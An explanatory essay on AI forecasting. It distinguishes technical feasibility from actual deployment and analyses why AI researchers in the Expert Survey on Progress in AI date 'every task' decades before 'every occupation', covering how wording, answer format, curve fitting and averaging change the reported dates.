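# Technical Feasibility and Actual Deployment as Separate Targets in AI Forecasting

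## What each kind of question asks

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some stated point, usually by asking experts or extending a trend. Many of its questions are about work. Questions about feasibility ask when machines could do a kind of work to a given standard, whether or not anyone uses them. Questions about deployment, which many authors call adoption, ask when machines will actually be doing the work in firms, households or governments. The deployment lag is the time between a task becoming feasible for machines and machines doing a stated share of it.

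An everyday question like "When will AI take over bookkeeping?" can be about technical feasibility or actual deployment, and someone could consistently answer "2030" to the first and "2050" to the second.

Much of the evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from one survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. The survey's best-known results are a forecast date for machines outdoing people at every task and a much later one for every occupation. Readers often mistake the later date for a forecast of deployment. The mistake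 is easier to see with finer distinctions than feasibility and deployment alone.

### A ladder of targets

One part of a bookkeeper's job is closing a small company's books each month, which means entering the invoices and receipts, matching them to the bank statement and tracking down whatever is missing. A forecaster could ask at least seven different questions about automating this work. The dates below are invented for illustration and are given in years from the first success in a test.

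| Target | Sample question | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| Does it once in a test | When will an AI system first close one company's monthly books correctly in a test? | Year 0 |
| Does it reliably | When will a system get the books right for 99 companies in 100, with nobody correcting it? | Year 2 |
| Does it more cheaply | When will such a system cost less than a bookkeeper for the same work? | Year 3 |
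| Is on sale | When will a vendor offer such a system to any company that wants one? | Year 4 |
| Has some users | When will 5% of small companies keep their books this way? | Year 6 |
| Does most of the work | When will machines close more than half of all small companies' books? | Year 13 |
| Has replaced everyone | When will no company pay a person to keep books? | Year 44, or never |

The upper three rows concern feasibility and the lower three deployment, with the product launch somewhere in between. A single success in a test is weak evidence of the error rate over a hundred companies, and a very accurate system can still cost more to run than a bookkeeper charges. After that, the dates depend on when a vendor decides to sell the system and when companies decide to buy it. Some companies will put it off for years, for reasons that have little to do with what the system can do.

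So three forecasters can answer "year 3", "year 13" and "never" while expecting exactly the same future for bookkeeping, because they are answering different questions. The deployment lag is also ambiguous unless the forecaster states the starting standard and the share of companies or work to be reached. After the machine becomes reliable and cheaper, it takes three years to reach 5% of companies and ten years to reach half of the work. Counted from the first success in a test, reaching half of the work takes thirteen years.

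The ladder's rows run in order only if every question concerns a machine that works alone. Suppose most bookkeepers let software enter four-fifths of their invoices and then check the result. Machines would already do most of the entries, even if no machine could yet close the books without help. Partial use can come well before full ability, so a forecaster comparing dates has to check that both questions are about the same kind of machine.

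### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The survey's first milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The word "unaided" means that bookkeeping software does not qualify if a bookkeeper checks its entries. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person also fails the test, no matter how many hours it saves.

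"Every" means that the date depends on the last task machines learn to do. If machines can keep perfect books but cannot install the wiring in a new house (a task on the survey's list), HLMI has not been reached. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this "a very high bar" and points out that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, that they deliberately tightened an older survey's definition, which required only a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They note that looser definitions should, other things equal, produce earlier dates.

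"Better and more cheaply" sets two conditions, and the second is economic. Suppose a machine closes a set of books flawlessly at a running cost of $200, and a bookkeeper charges $150. The machine does not yet meet the survey's standard. If the price of computing halves and the running cost falls to $100, the machine meets the standard without getting any better at bookkeeping. In a country where bookkeepers charge $400, it would have met the standard from the start. The definition specifies neither a country nor a wage, so respondents have to supply their own. Some feasibility questions leave cost out. One milestone in the 2016 survey asked when AI could provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". Economics can therefore be part of a feasibility question as well as a deployment question. The HLMI question includes prices but does not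 ask whether anyone acts on them.

The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" removes the lower rows of the table from the question. Respondents must also ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This moves the question further from deployment, because people may keep a job for a very long time if customers or the law require a person to do it. Finally, respondents should assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so the HLMI date is a conditional forecast.

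The second milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents are again told to think of feasibility, not adoption. FAOL arrives once every occupation is fully automatable. The definition requires only that such "machines could be built", so nobody has to have built them, let alone sold them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes respondents as estimating when HLMI would exist, so on a strict reading the FAOL wording requires slightly less on this point.

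Both milestones therefore belong on the third row of the table, applied to all tasks or all occupations at once. FAOL can even arrive a little before any machine meets that row's standard. For narrower tasks, the survey similarly calls a task feasible if a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try, and it tells respondents to ignore whether any lab would try. By that standard, a task can be feasible before any machine has done it.

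FAOL is commonly misread as the last row because "full automation" sounds like something that has already been deployed. The survey's own publications have not always been clear about this. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives a 50% chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years", which a reader who never reaches the definition will take to mean that people have lost those jobs. A former AI Impacts employee writes in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that the phrase "full automation of labor" may well feel more like adoption than "high-level machine intelligence" does, even though the survey told respondents not to think that way. As worded, FAOL could be reached while every bookkeeper still has a job, because it requires only that the occupation could be automated. The last row would normally come later still, if at all. Since both milestones are about feasibility,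 the years between their medians in the 2023 round (2047 for HLMI, 2116 for FAOL) do not measure a deployment lag.

Most other well-known targets also concern ability. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth, though its definitions vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that the 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework requires only the potential to substitute for human labor, because legal, ethical and safety concerns, which are not technical, can hold back deployment. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tests AI for the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person and states that the result is not "a direct predictor of automation or economic diffusion" (the spread of a technology among its possible users).

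In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This milestone is trickier to classify because its definition involves firing people. Roughly, it arrives when a company would rather fire its whole human research staff and work with AI alone than keep the world's best human team and have no AI. The definition measures ability because it depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, so the company can meet it without dismissing anyone.

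Questions about effects lie beyond the ladder. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". AI could hardly fit that description without very wide use, so such a forecast implies deployment even where the wording does not mention it.

### Probabilities, median years and the two answer formats

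Hardly anyone can name the year a machine will pass one of these tests, so survey respondents give probabilities instead. A full answer is a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 estimates when machines will be able to do all of a bookkeeper's work better and more cheaply. She gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. Joining these points with straight lines gives a rough curve. Her median year is 2040, where the curve crosses 50%. She thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by then, and the other 50% includes the chance that it never happens.

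A survey can ask about the same curve in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities format, it gives probabilities and asks for years: "By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance?" The respondent answers 2030, 2040 and 2080. In the fixed-years format, it gives years and asks for probabilities. The 2023 survey's HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which for her means 2036, 2046 and 2066. From her curve, she answers 34%, 56% and 76%. All six answers lie on the same curve, which a perfectly consistent person would draw whichever set of questions she received. But Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that people answer the two formats differently, although they are logically equivalent, and that the fixed-years format tends to produce later dates. Grace explains in *FAQ* that each respondent therefore sees only one format throughout, to limit confusion. The survey combines the two groups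 afterwards.

The median alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. A second forecaster might give 10% by 2038, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2043. He has the same median as the first forecaster, but he gives an 80% chance that the event happens between 2038 and 2043, while she sees a real chance that it happens within four years and a real chance that it is more than half a century away. For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues that summaries should give at least two points on the curve, not only the median.

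A survey's median year is usually not the middle respondent's answer. ESPAI fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves' probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average crosses 50%. If one respondent gives a 20% chance by 2040 and another gives 80%, the average is 50% and the pair's median year is 2040, though neither of them would have given even odds for that year. The fitted curves also eventually approach 100%, which amounts to assuming that everyone thinks the event will happen at some point. That assumption is probably too strong for a milestone as demanding as automating every occupation.

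Each row of the table has its own cumulative distribution, but the distributions constrain one another. If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more likely than the other to have happened by any given year. The forecaster who gives a 34% chance that machines will be able to do all of a bookkeeper's work better and more cheaply by 2036 can give at most a 34% chance that they will have that ability and also be doing most of the work by then. She can give a much lower probability, depending on how long she expects deployment to lag behind ability.

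## Reading the gap between "every task" and "every occupation"

In October 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Both questions concern ability, and occupations consist of tasks, so it is unclear what machines would still have to learn in the 69 years between. Most of the proposed explanations concern how respondents understood the questions, and the survey's data can test several of them.

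### Who answered which question

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. The researchers kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI. They also offered $50, because a paid pilot group had responded at a substantially higher rate than an unpaid one.

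The earlier rounds were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors. The wider pool in 2023 probably did not change the results much, since that round's NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample.

To fit in more questions, Grace explains, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random subset of the survey, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Some participants were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL, so nobody answered both. In 2023 there were 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

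The gap almost certainly comes from the questions themselves. Differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain it, because respondents were assigned to a question at random. For example, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. If most of the former had been in the HLMI group, the HLMI date would have come out earlier, but random assignment spreads them over both groups. People who ignored the invitation can't explain the gap either, since they are missing from both groups alike. Few respondents skipped questions. Even for the most skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher would be automatable, 90% of those who saw it answered.

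### The dates in three rounds

| Round | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap exceeded sixty years in every survey, so it isn't a fluke of one sample, but its size is much less stable. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Over the next fourteen months or so, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier.

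The two forecasts are also much closer together at 10% probability than at 50%. In 2023, respondents on average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years. Counted from the survey date, FAOL took about three and a half times as long as HLMI to reach 10% (14 years against 4) and almost four times as long to reach 50% (93 years against 24). Respondents to the FAOL question seem to have lengthened the whole forecast by a roughly constant factor. If they had all added a fixed wait to the date they would have given for HLMI, the gap would be the same at 10% as at 50%.

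AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round, with 1,580 respondents, under a headline that ends "sooner than we thought", so the 2023 medians are best read as a record of what researchers expected in October 2023. The headline could mean an earlier date for HLMI, for FAOL or for both, so we can't tell from it whether the gap has narrowed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters or the public. Because his comparison covers short-range forecasts, it casts doubt on the HLMI and FAOL dates but doesn't show which is more accurate.

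AI Impacts has known about the gap since the first round. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), a summary of that year's results for AI Impacts, Grace gave a single headline date for HLMI and noted that it "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski later pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023 and got a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense if both groups were dating the same event and gave different dates because of the wording, but if they had different events in mind, the pooled median doesn't estimate the date of either one.

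### Why the order is odd

Entering invoices is one of a bookkeeper's tasks, and closing the monthly books is a larger task that includes it. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper's whole job is one long, complicated task, and so is every other occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. HLMI would then imply FAOL, so FAOL should arrive at the same time or earlier. It might well arrive earlier if "every task" also includes things that nobody does for a living.

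The chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. The average HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, so the FAOL curve should reach 50% by then as well, but it doesn't until 2116.

Still, the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted himself. Suppose Anna answers the question about tasks with 2047 and Ben answers the one about occupations with 2116. With only two people, the natural explanation would be that Ben expects slower progress. That explanation doesn't work for two large random groups, because both should contain about the same mix of people who expect faster and slower progress.

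The survey averages the respondents' curves, so if every respondent would have given FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year, the average FAOL curve would be at least as high as the HLMI curve. In all three rounds it is lower. Unless all three results are due to chance, at least some respondents would have dated FAOL later than HLMI if AI Impacts had asked them the two questions on separate days, though they might have answered differently if they had seen both questions together.

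Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They suggest that if the two milestones are really one event, the difference looks like a framing effect, meaning that how the question was asked changed the answer. Framing did affect answers in this survey, since changing the answer format alone moved the 50% date for HLMI from 17 years away to 34. But the gap between HLMI and FAOL is about four times as large as that shift.

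### Adoption as a misreading

Respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it asked when people will have lost their jobs, a mistake that the name "full automation of labor" makes easy. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues consider this misreading possible because of their question testing, in which trial respondents explained aloud how they understood each question.

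However, respondents would have had to miss more than one instruction to consider feasibility. The definition of "fully automatable" includes one, and in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, a later question adds "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption" shortly before the FAOL question.

The dates for individual jobs are better evidence against the misreading. Before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In 2023 their average 50% dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople were roughly a decade away. Those dates are unremarkable as forecasts of ability, but as forecasts of deployment they would mean that nobody would drive a truck or serve in a shop for a living by the mid-2030s, and few respondents can have meant that. Most of them seem to have understood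 "automatable" correctly at the start of the block. If they switched to forecasting adoption, they did so at the last question, where the phrase "full automation" appears.

The misreading also implies a peculiar future in which employers go on paying people for seventy years after machines can do every job better and more cheaply. Laws and the cost of replacing equipment could preserve some jobs for that long, but competition would push companies to automate. A company that has automated everything except its chief executive can move only as fast as the chief executive decides, and a rival that has automated that job too could overtake it. A respondent could still expect human employment to last that long, but this would be a strong claim about the economy, and nothing in the survey shows that many respondents believe it.

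The gap between the curves grows from 10 years to 69. If all respondents had expected the same fixed deployment lag, the gap would have stayed constant. It could grow if respondents were very uncertain about the lag, or if only some of them had one in mind. In the latter case, the 69 years would be a blend of two readings of the question, not anyone's estimate of how long deployment takes.

### What counts as a task

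The strange order also appears for single occupations. In the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues found later dates for surgeon and AI researcher than for any of the 39 narrower tasks in the survey. One of those tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, had a later date than HLMI. The answers therefore put the automation of one job, AI research, after the time when machines can do every task. An explanation that applies only to the phrase "full automation of labor" can't account for this, because the questions about single jobs don't depend on it.

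Respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than the survey intended. The 2024 preprint raises the possibility that they included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. This explanation fits surgery but not AI research, nearly all of which happens at a computer. It also doesn't fit truck drivers and shop assistants, who do physical work but whose jobs got early dates. The survey's list of tasks includes folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and wiring a house. Respondents who saw some of these had little reason to think that only mental work counted, although most people saw only four tasks from the list. Physical work may explain part of the gap, but probably a small part.

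Another version is that tasks are easier to specify than jobs. Tasks tend to have a beginning, an end and a way to check the result, but jobs also include work that nobody has written down. For example, a bookkeeper notices that a supplier has started sending every invoice twice, decides whether to call the client, and answers for it if the tax office later objects. Someone might expect machines to do any work that can be written as instructions long before they can take over this unwritten part.

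The answers about AI research fit this reading. Respondents gave at least even odds that AI could fine-tune a large language model (adapt an existing model with further training) by 2028. They expected machines to produce a machine-learning paper before HLMI, but expected the whole job of AI researcher to be automated only after HLMI. None of this work requires robot hands, so the difference seems to come from parts of the job beyond its recognizable tasks.

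There are two reasons for caution. First, machines have to do the occupations more cheaply than people, but not the narrower tasks. Grace and colleagues warn that such differences in format may influence the answers. This difference weakens the comparison between an occupation and a narrow task, but not between an occupation and HLMI, which share the "better and more cheaply" standard. Second, the respondents were judging their own profession, and they know its unwritten parts unusually well but may also overrate them.

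On this reading, respondents reject the inference from "every task" to "every occupation" because they don't regard a job as one big task. The order of their dates is then consistent. The survey never defines "task", so its definitions don't establish whether they are right.

### The questions that come before FAOL

Respondents to the AI Impacts questionnaire have already thought about jobs that are hard to automate just before they reach the FAOL question. They first answer questions about the four occupations. They then name an occupation they think will be among the last to become fully automatable and, in the fixed-years version, estimate the chance that it will become so within 10, 20 or 50 years.

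Suppose a respondent names "judge" as an especially difficult job to automate and gives it a 20% chance of being automated within fifty years. He can't then consistently give full automation of labor (FAOL) more than 20% over the same period, because FAOL includes judges. Grace and colleagues mention this series of job questions as a difference between the two question blocks. Someone asked about "every task" without first answering such questions may think of a few typical tasks and overlook the difficult ones.

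This can explain why FAOL came out later than all four named jobs. It is less helpful for the surgeon and AI researcher dates, because respondents give those before they have to name a job that will be automated last. So the gap may have two steps, in which respondents first expect some whole jobs to take longer than "every task", then push their estimate later still when they search for the most difficult job.

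The existing data allow a partial check, because the same people gave dates for both their chosen occupation and FAOL, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers. If the preceding question sets the FAOL date, the two dates should be nearly identical for most respondents. They would also be close if respondents had independently reasoned that FAOL has to wait for the last job, so a match would not confirm this explanation, but a weak relationship between the dates would be strong evidence against it.

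A similar check is possible for HLMI. Each respondent estimated dates for four tasks drawn at random from the 39. Some will have drawn mostly games, and others harder tasks, such as proving a mathematical theorem or wiring a house. If those who saw the harder tasks before the HLMI question gave later HLMI dates, then how respondents interpret "every task" depends largely on the tasks they have just read about.

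### Disrupted science and machines in charge

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption of undisrupted science. People answering the FAOL question were free to allow for a war, a collapse or a long halt to AI research, any of which could push the date back. This difference in wording could therefore help explain why the FAOL forecasts are later.

It is probably far too small. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that disruption accounts for the whole difference. The HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so on a straight line it is at about 30% in 2037. The FAOL curve is at 10% in that year. For disruption to turn 30% into 10%, it would have to prevent two-thirds of the successes that would otherwise have come by 2037:

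0.30 × (1 − d) = 0.10, so d ≈ 0.67.

The calculation treats disruption as equally likely whether AI would otherwise have advanced quickly or slowly. Even so, respondents would have needed to expect a roughly two-in-three chance that a disaster would disrupt science within fourteen years. Their median answers on whether AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Extinction is a much narrower event than a disruption of science, but those figures are still far below 67%. The FAOL group would also have had to think of disruption without being prompted by their question.

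Another proposed explanation is psychological. The full list of occupations includes chief executives, generals and heads of government, so if all of them were automated, machines could make the most important decisions. Many people think of AI as a tool that somebody controls, and they may place full automation far in the future because they don't want to picture machines in charge.

One result from the survey gives this some support. Respondents in 2023 rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below even odds. But between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so a large share of them were willing to contemplate very bad outcomes. The explanation also fits the case of surgeons poorly, because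 automating surgery wouldn't put machines in charge of the world. And "every task" includes every decision, so anyone who dislikes the idea of machines governing should balk at HLMI too, unless the word "task" keeps them from thinking of it. If it does, this explanation is a special case of the one about what a task is.

Resistance of this kind should produce answers of "never". AI Impacts keeps such answers and records them as 100 million years, so an analyst could check whether they are more common for FAOL than for HLMI. The analyst could also look at which occupations respondents named as the last to be automated, since answers like "president" and "judge" would fit the explanation much better than answers like "plumber".

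### How firm the FAOL answers are

These explanations all assume that respondents had a fairly definite FAOL date in mind, but some may have made one up on the spot. The date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks more like loosely held guesses than a stable opinion that changes with the news. The earlier rounds were also small, and only some of their respondents saw the question, so a modest number of extreme answers could have moved the result a lot. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so any date after 2073 for them comes from extending a curve beyond their last answer.

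The HLMI answers also have problems. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates by the recent rounds, although the HLMI date had moved earlier. This would be strange if respondents based their HLMI date on their expectations for particular tasks. They may instead be reporting a general impression of how close AI is to human level, which can change a great deal in a year like 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

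Respondents to the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median time to human level would be 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. However, this estimate treats each area separately, and AI can do "every task" only once the slowest area reaches human level. The estimate therefore supports early dates for much of AI, but it doesn't show that the last tasks or jobs will follow soon after.

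The explanation based on the meaning of "task" has the best support, because it fits the late dates for surgeons and AI researchers. The search for an especially difficult job probably adds to the gap at the FAOL question itself. Some respondents may also have started thinking about adoption at that question, but the early dates for truck drivers make it unlikely that most respondents read the whole block that way. Disrupted science looks like a minor factor. The size of each effect can't be measured, because every round has combined the same differences in the same way.

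### An experiment that would separate the explanations

AI Impacts could separate them by varying one difference at a time. Each participant would answer three blocks in random order: HLMI, FAOL and an explicit adoption version of FAOL. The adoption question could ask when machines will be doing all the work in every occupation, with no employer paying a person to do any of it. Like the other two, it would exclude jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself.

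The random order matters because earlier questions affect answers to later ones. Someone who has just read about adoption will probably notice that FAOL is about something else, so the cleanest comparison uses only the block each person answers first. With 2,400 participants, about 800 would begin with each block, slightly more than the 774 who answered the FAOL question in 2023. The later blocks would show how the same person answers when dating both milestones.

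Two further random assignments would vary the wording. Half the participants would get the FAOL question without the preceding questions about particular jobs. Independently of that split, half would see the assumption of undisrupted science in all three blocks, and the rest would see it in none. The assumption works as well with occupations as with tasks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) attached it to a question about machines that could carry out "most human professions".

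| Explanation | Comparison | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents read FAOL as adoption | FAOL against the adoption version, first blocks only | The two dates are about the same |
| An occupation is more than its tasks | HLMI against FAOL from the same person | FAOL stays later even when the person sees both |
| Earlier questions bring difficult jobs to mind | FAOL with and without the questions about jobs | FAOL comes earlier without them |
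| Only HLMI assumes undisrupted science | FAOL with and without the assumption | FAOL comes earlier with it |
| Respondents resist machines in charge | FAOL for all jobs against FAOL without positions of authority | Leaving out leaders brings the date much closer |

The last comparison needs an extra version of the FAOL question, which could go to a small random group. The others need only the three blocks and the two changes in wording. More than one comparison could show an effect, and the effect sizes would then show how much each explanation contributes. If FAOL moved twenty years earlier without the questions about jobs and two years earlier with the assumption about science, the order of questions would matter far more than disruption.

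People who answer both HLMI and FAOL may notice a tension between their answers and want to revise the first. The survey should let them do so and record both the original and the revision. If most of them moved the two dates closer together, the original gap would largely reflect a connection they hadn't considered. If they kept FAOL decades after HLMI, they would be confirming that they distinguish between tasks and jobs. Researchers could then use a short follow-up question to ask what a machine that had mastered every task would still be unable to do in a job.

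## Checking how wording, answer format and averaging move the date

Even when all respondents understand a question the same way, researchers must choose how respondents express their uncertainty, what curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine several hundred curves into one that gives a year like 2047 or 2116. Some of these choices move that year by decades, while others that look just as important hardly move it.

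### Naming a year or giving a probability

The 50% date for HLMI in the 2023 survey differed by 17 years between the two answer formats. Grace and colleagues report 2040 for respondents who named years and 2057 for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 would have been seven years earlier if everyone had named years, and ten years later if everyone had given probabilities.

This difference is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The format doesn't explain that drop, since both rounds used both formats, and even 34 years is less than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers. But someone comparing two surveys with different formats could easily see a shift of that size even if nobody had changed their mind.

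The answer format also affects forecasts for single jobs. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer for retail salespeople was a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski finds that among people who named years, a 50% date of 2043 was later than about 85% of the answers. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held such different views about shop work beforehand.

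Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also found this effect when they surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Respondents who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities, which would cut a 40-year wait to about 17 years. These results don't show which format is more accurate. Grace explains that AI Impacts keeps the different versions of its questions because the answers depend on which version is asked, and she recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

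Adamczewski also reports the answers as respondents typed them, before anyone fitted a curve. These are the medians from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | (no question) |
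| Chance within 50 years | (no question) | 10% |

The gap between tasks and occupations already appears in the answers to both question formats, so the order of the two milestones doesn't come from the statistics. People who named years put the 50% date for FAOL 50 years after the one for HLMI. People who gave probabilities thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and FAOL only a 10% chance within 50.

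The size of the gap depends on which dates are used. The only raw 50% dates for both milestones are 50 years apart, while the published ones are 69 years apart. Most FAOL respondents who gave probabilities never reached 50%, so they have no raw 50% date.

### Drawing a curve through three answers

An analyst can't average the raw answers directly, because respondents may state different points on their probability curves. If one respondent names 2093 as her 50% year and another gives a 10% chance by 2073, comparing them means guessing the rest of each curve. Respondents who gave probabilities also answered for different horizons, 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL, and "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in every survey round.

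AI Impacts fills in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers determine each curve, one for its shape and one for its scale. Two numbers are enough to match two answers exactly, but every respondent gave three, so a computer has to search for the curve that comes closest. What counts as closest depends on the measure of error. AI Impacts used squared error. If p is the probability the respondent gave and q is the probability on the curve, then

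squared error = Σ (p − q)²,

where the sum runs over the three answers.

Adamczewski thinks this is the wrong measure for probabilities near 0 or 1. In one of his examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the curve's odds were 777 times higher. Yet the squared error at that point is only about 0.01, the same as if the curve gave 60% where a respondent had said 50%. He prefers log loss, which is

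log loss = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Even a perfect fit has some log loss, so the relevant measure is the excess over that minimum. With natural logarithms, the excess is about 0.53 for the curve that turned 90% into 99.98% and about 0.02 for the one that turned 50% into 60%. By this measure, the first distortion is about 26 times as large.

He estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. In the worst cases, the curve passes through two of the points and completely misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer.

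Adamczewski fixed this in two ways, and the group's curve hardly moved either time. He first refitted the answers with log loss, then tried curves of his own design, which always pass through all three points and which he sells access to. Most of the original fits were decent, but he admits he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

Suppose a respondent gives the median FAOL answers from the table, 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years. Her 50% date falls after 2073, beyond the years she was asked about. Two standard families of curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, can both match her 2% and 10% exactly and come within one percentage point of her 0%. Her answers give no reason to prefer either curve, but the Weibull reaches 50% after 142 years, in 2165, and the lognormal after 229 years, in 2252.

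In 2116, however, the two curves are still close together, at 28% and 22%. Only about half of the FAOL respondents answered in her format. Even if all of them had given her answers, the choice of curve would move the whole group's average for 2116 by only about three percentage points, so it can have little effect on the group's date even when it shifts one person's by most of a century.

The choice of method should matter more in the far tail. Under the original method, the group's FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Half of the answers end at 2073, so the 2843 date probably reflects the gamma formula and the averaging more than anyone's expectations.

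### Merging the curves

For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities, while Adamczewski takes the median, the value that half of those probabilities exceed.

Suppose ten researchers forecast FAOL. Four give the same early forecast, and the other six give the same late one.

| Chance of FAOL by | Each of the 4 in the early camp | Each of the 6 in the late camp | Mean of all 10 | Median of all 10 |
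|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 80% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 2060 | 90% | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 2080 | 100% | 20% | 52% | 20% |
| 2100 | 100% | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| 2120 | 100% | 60% | 76% | 60% |

With straight lines between the rows, the mean curve crosses 50% in 2076 and the median curve in 2110, a 34-year gap from the same ten people's answers. The median curve matches the late camp's curve exactly because the middle two of the ten ranked answers both come from that camp. The early camp could move its dates by decades in either direction without changing the median year, as long as it stayed ahead of the late camp.

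The median can also move a lot when one person changes their answers. If one person leaves the late camp and adopts the early camp's answers, the camps are equal in size and both curves cross 50% in 2060. This moves the mean year by 16 years and the median year by 50.

The real FAOL answers look rather like this example. Adamczewski finds that for 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average passes 50% in 2116, a year for which probably few respondents gave an answer near 50%. The HLMI answers are also lopsided, but they don't form two such distinct clusters. The HLMI date of 2047 therefore describes what a typical researcher expected better than the FAOL date of 2116 does.

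For both milestones, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. A few people with high probabilities raise the mean in the early years, and a few with low probabilities lower it in the late years. These extreme answers affect the median less, so it makes researchers as a whole look more certain about the timing than the mean does.

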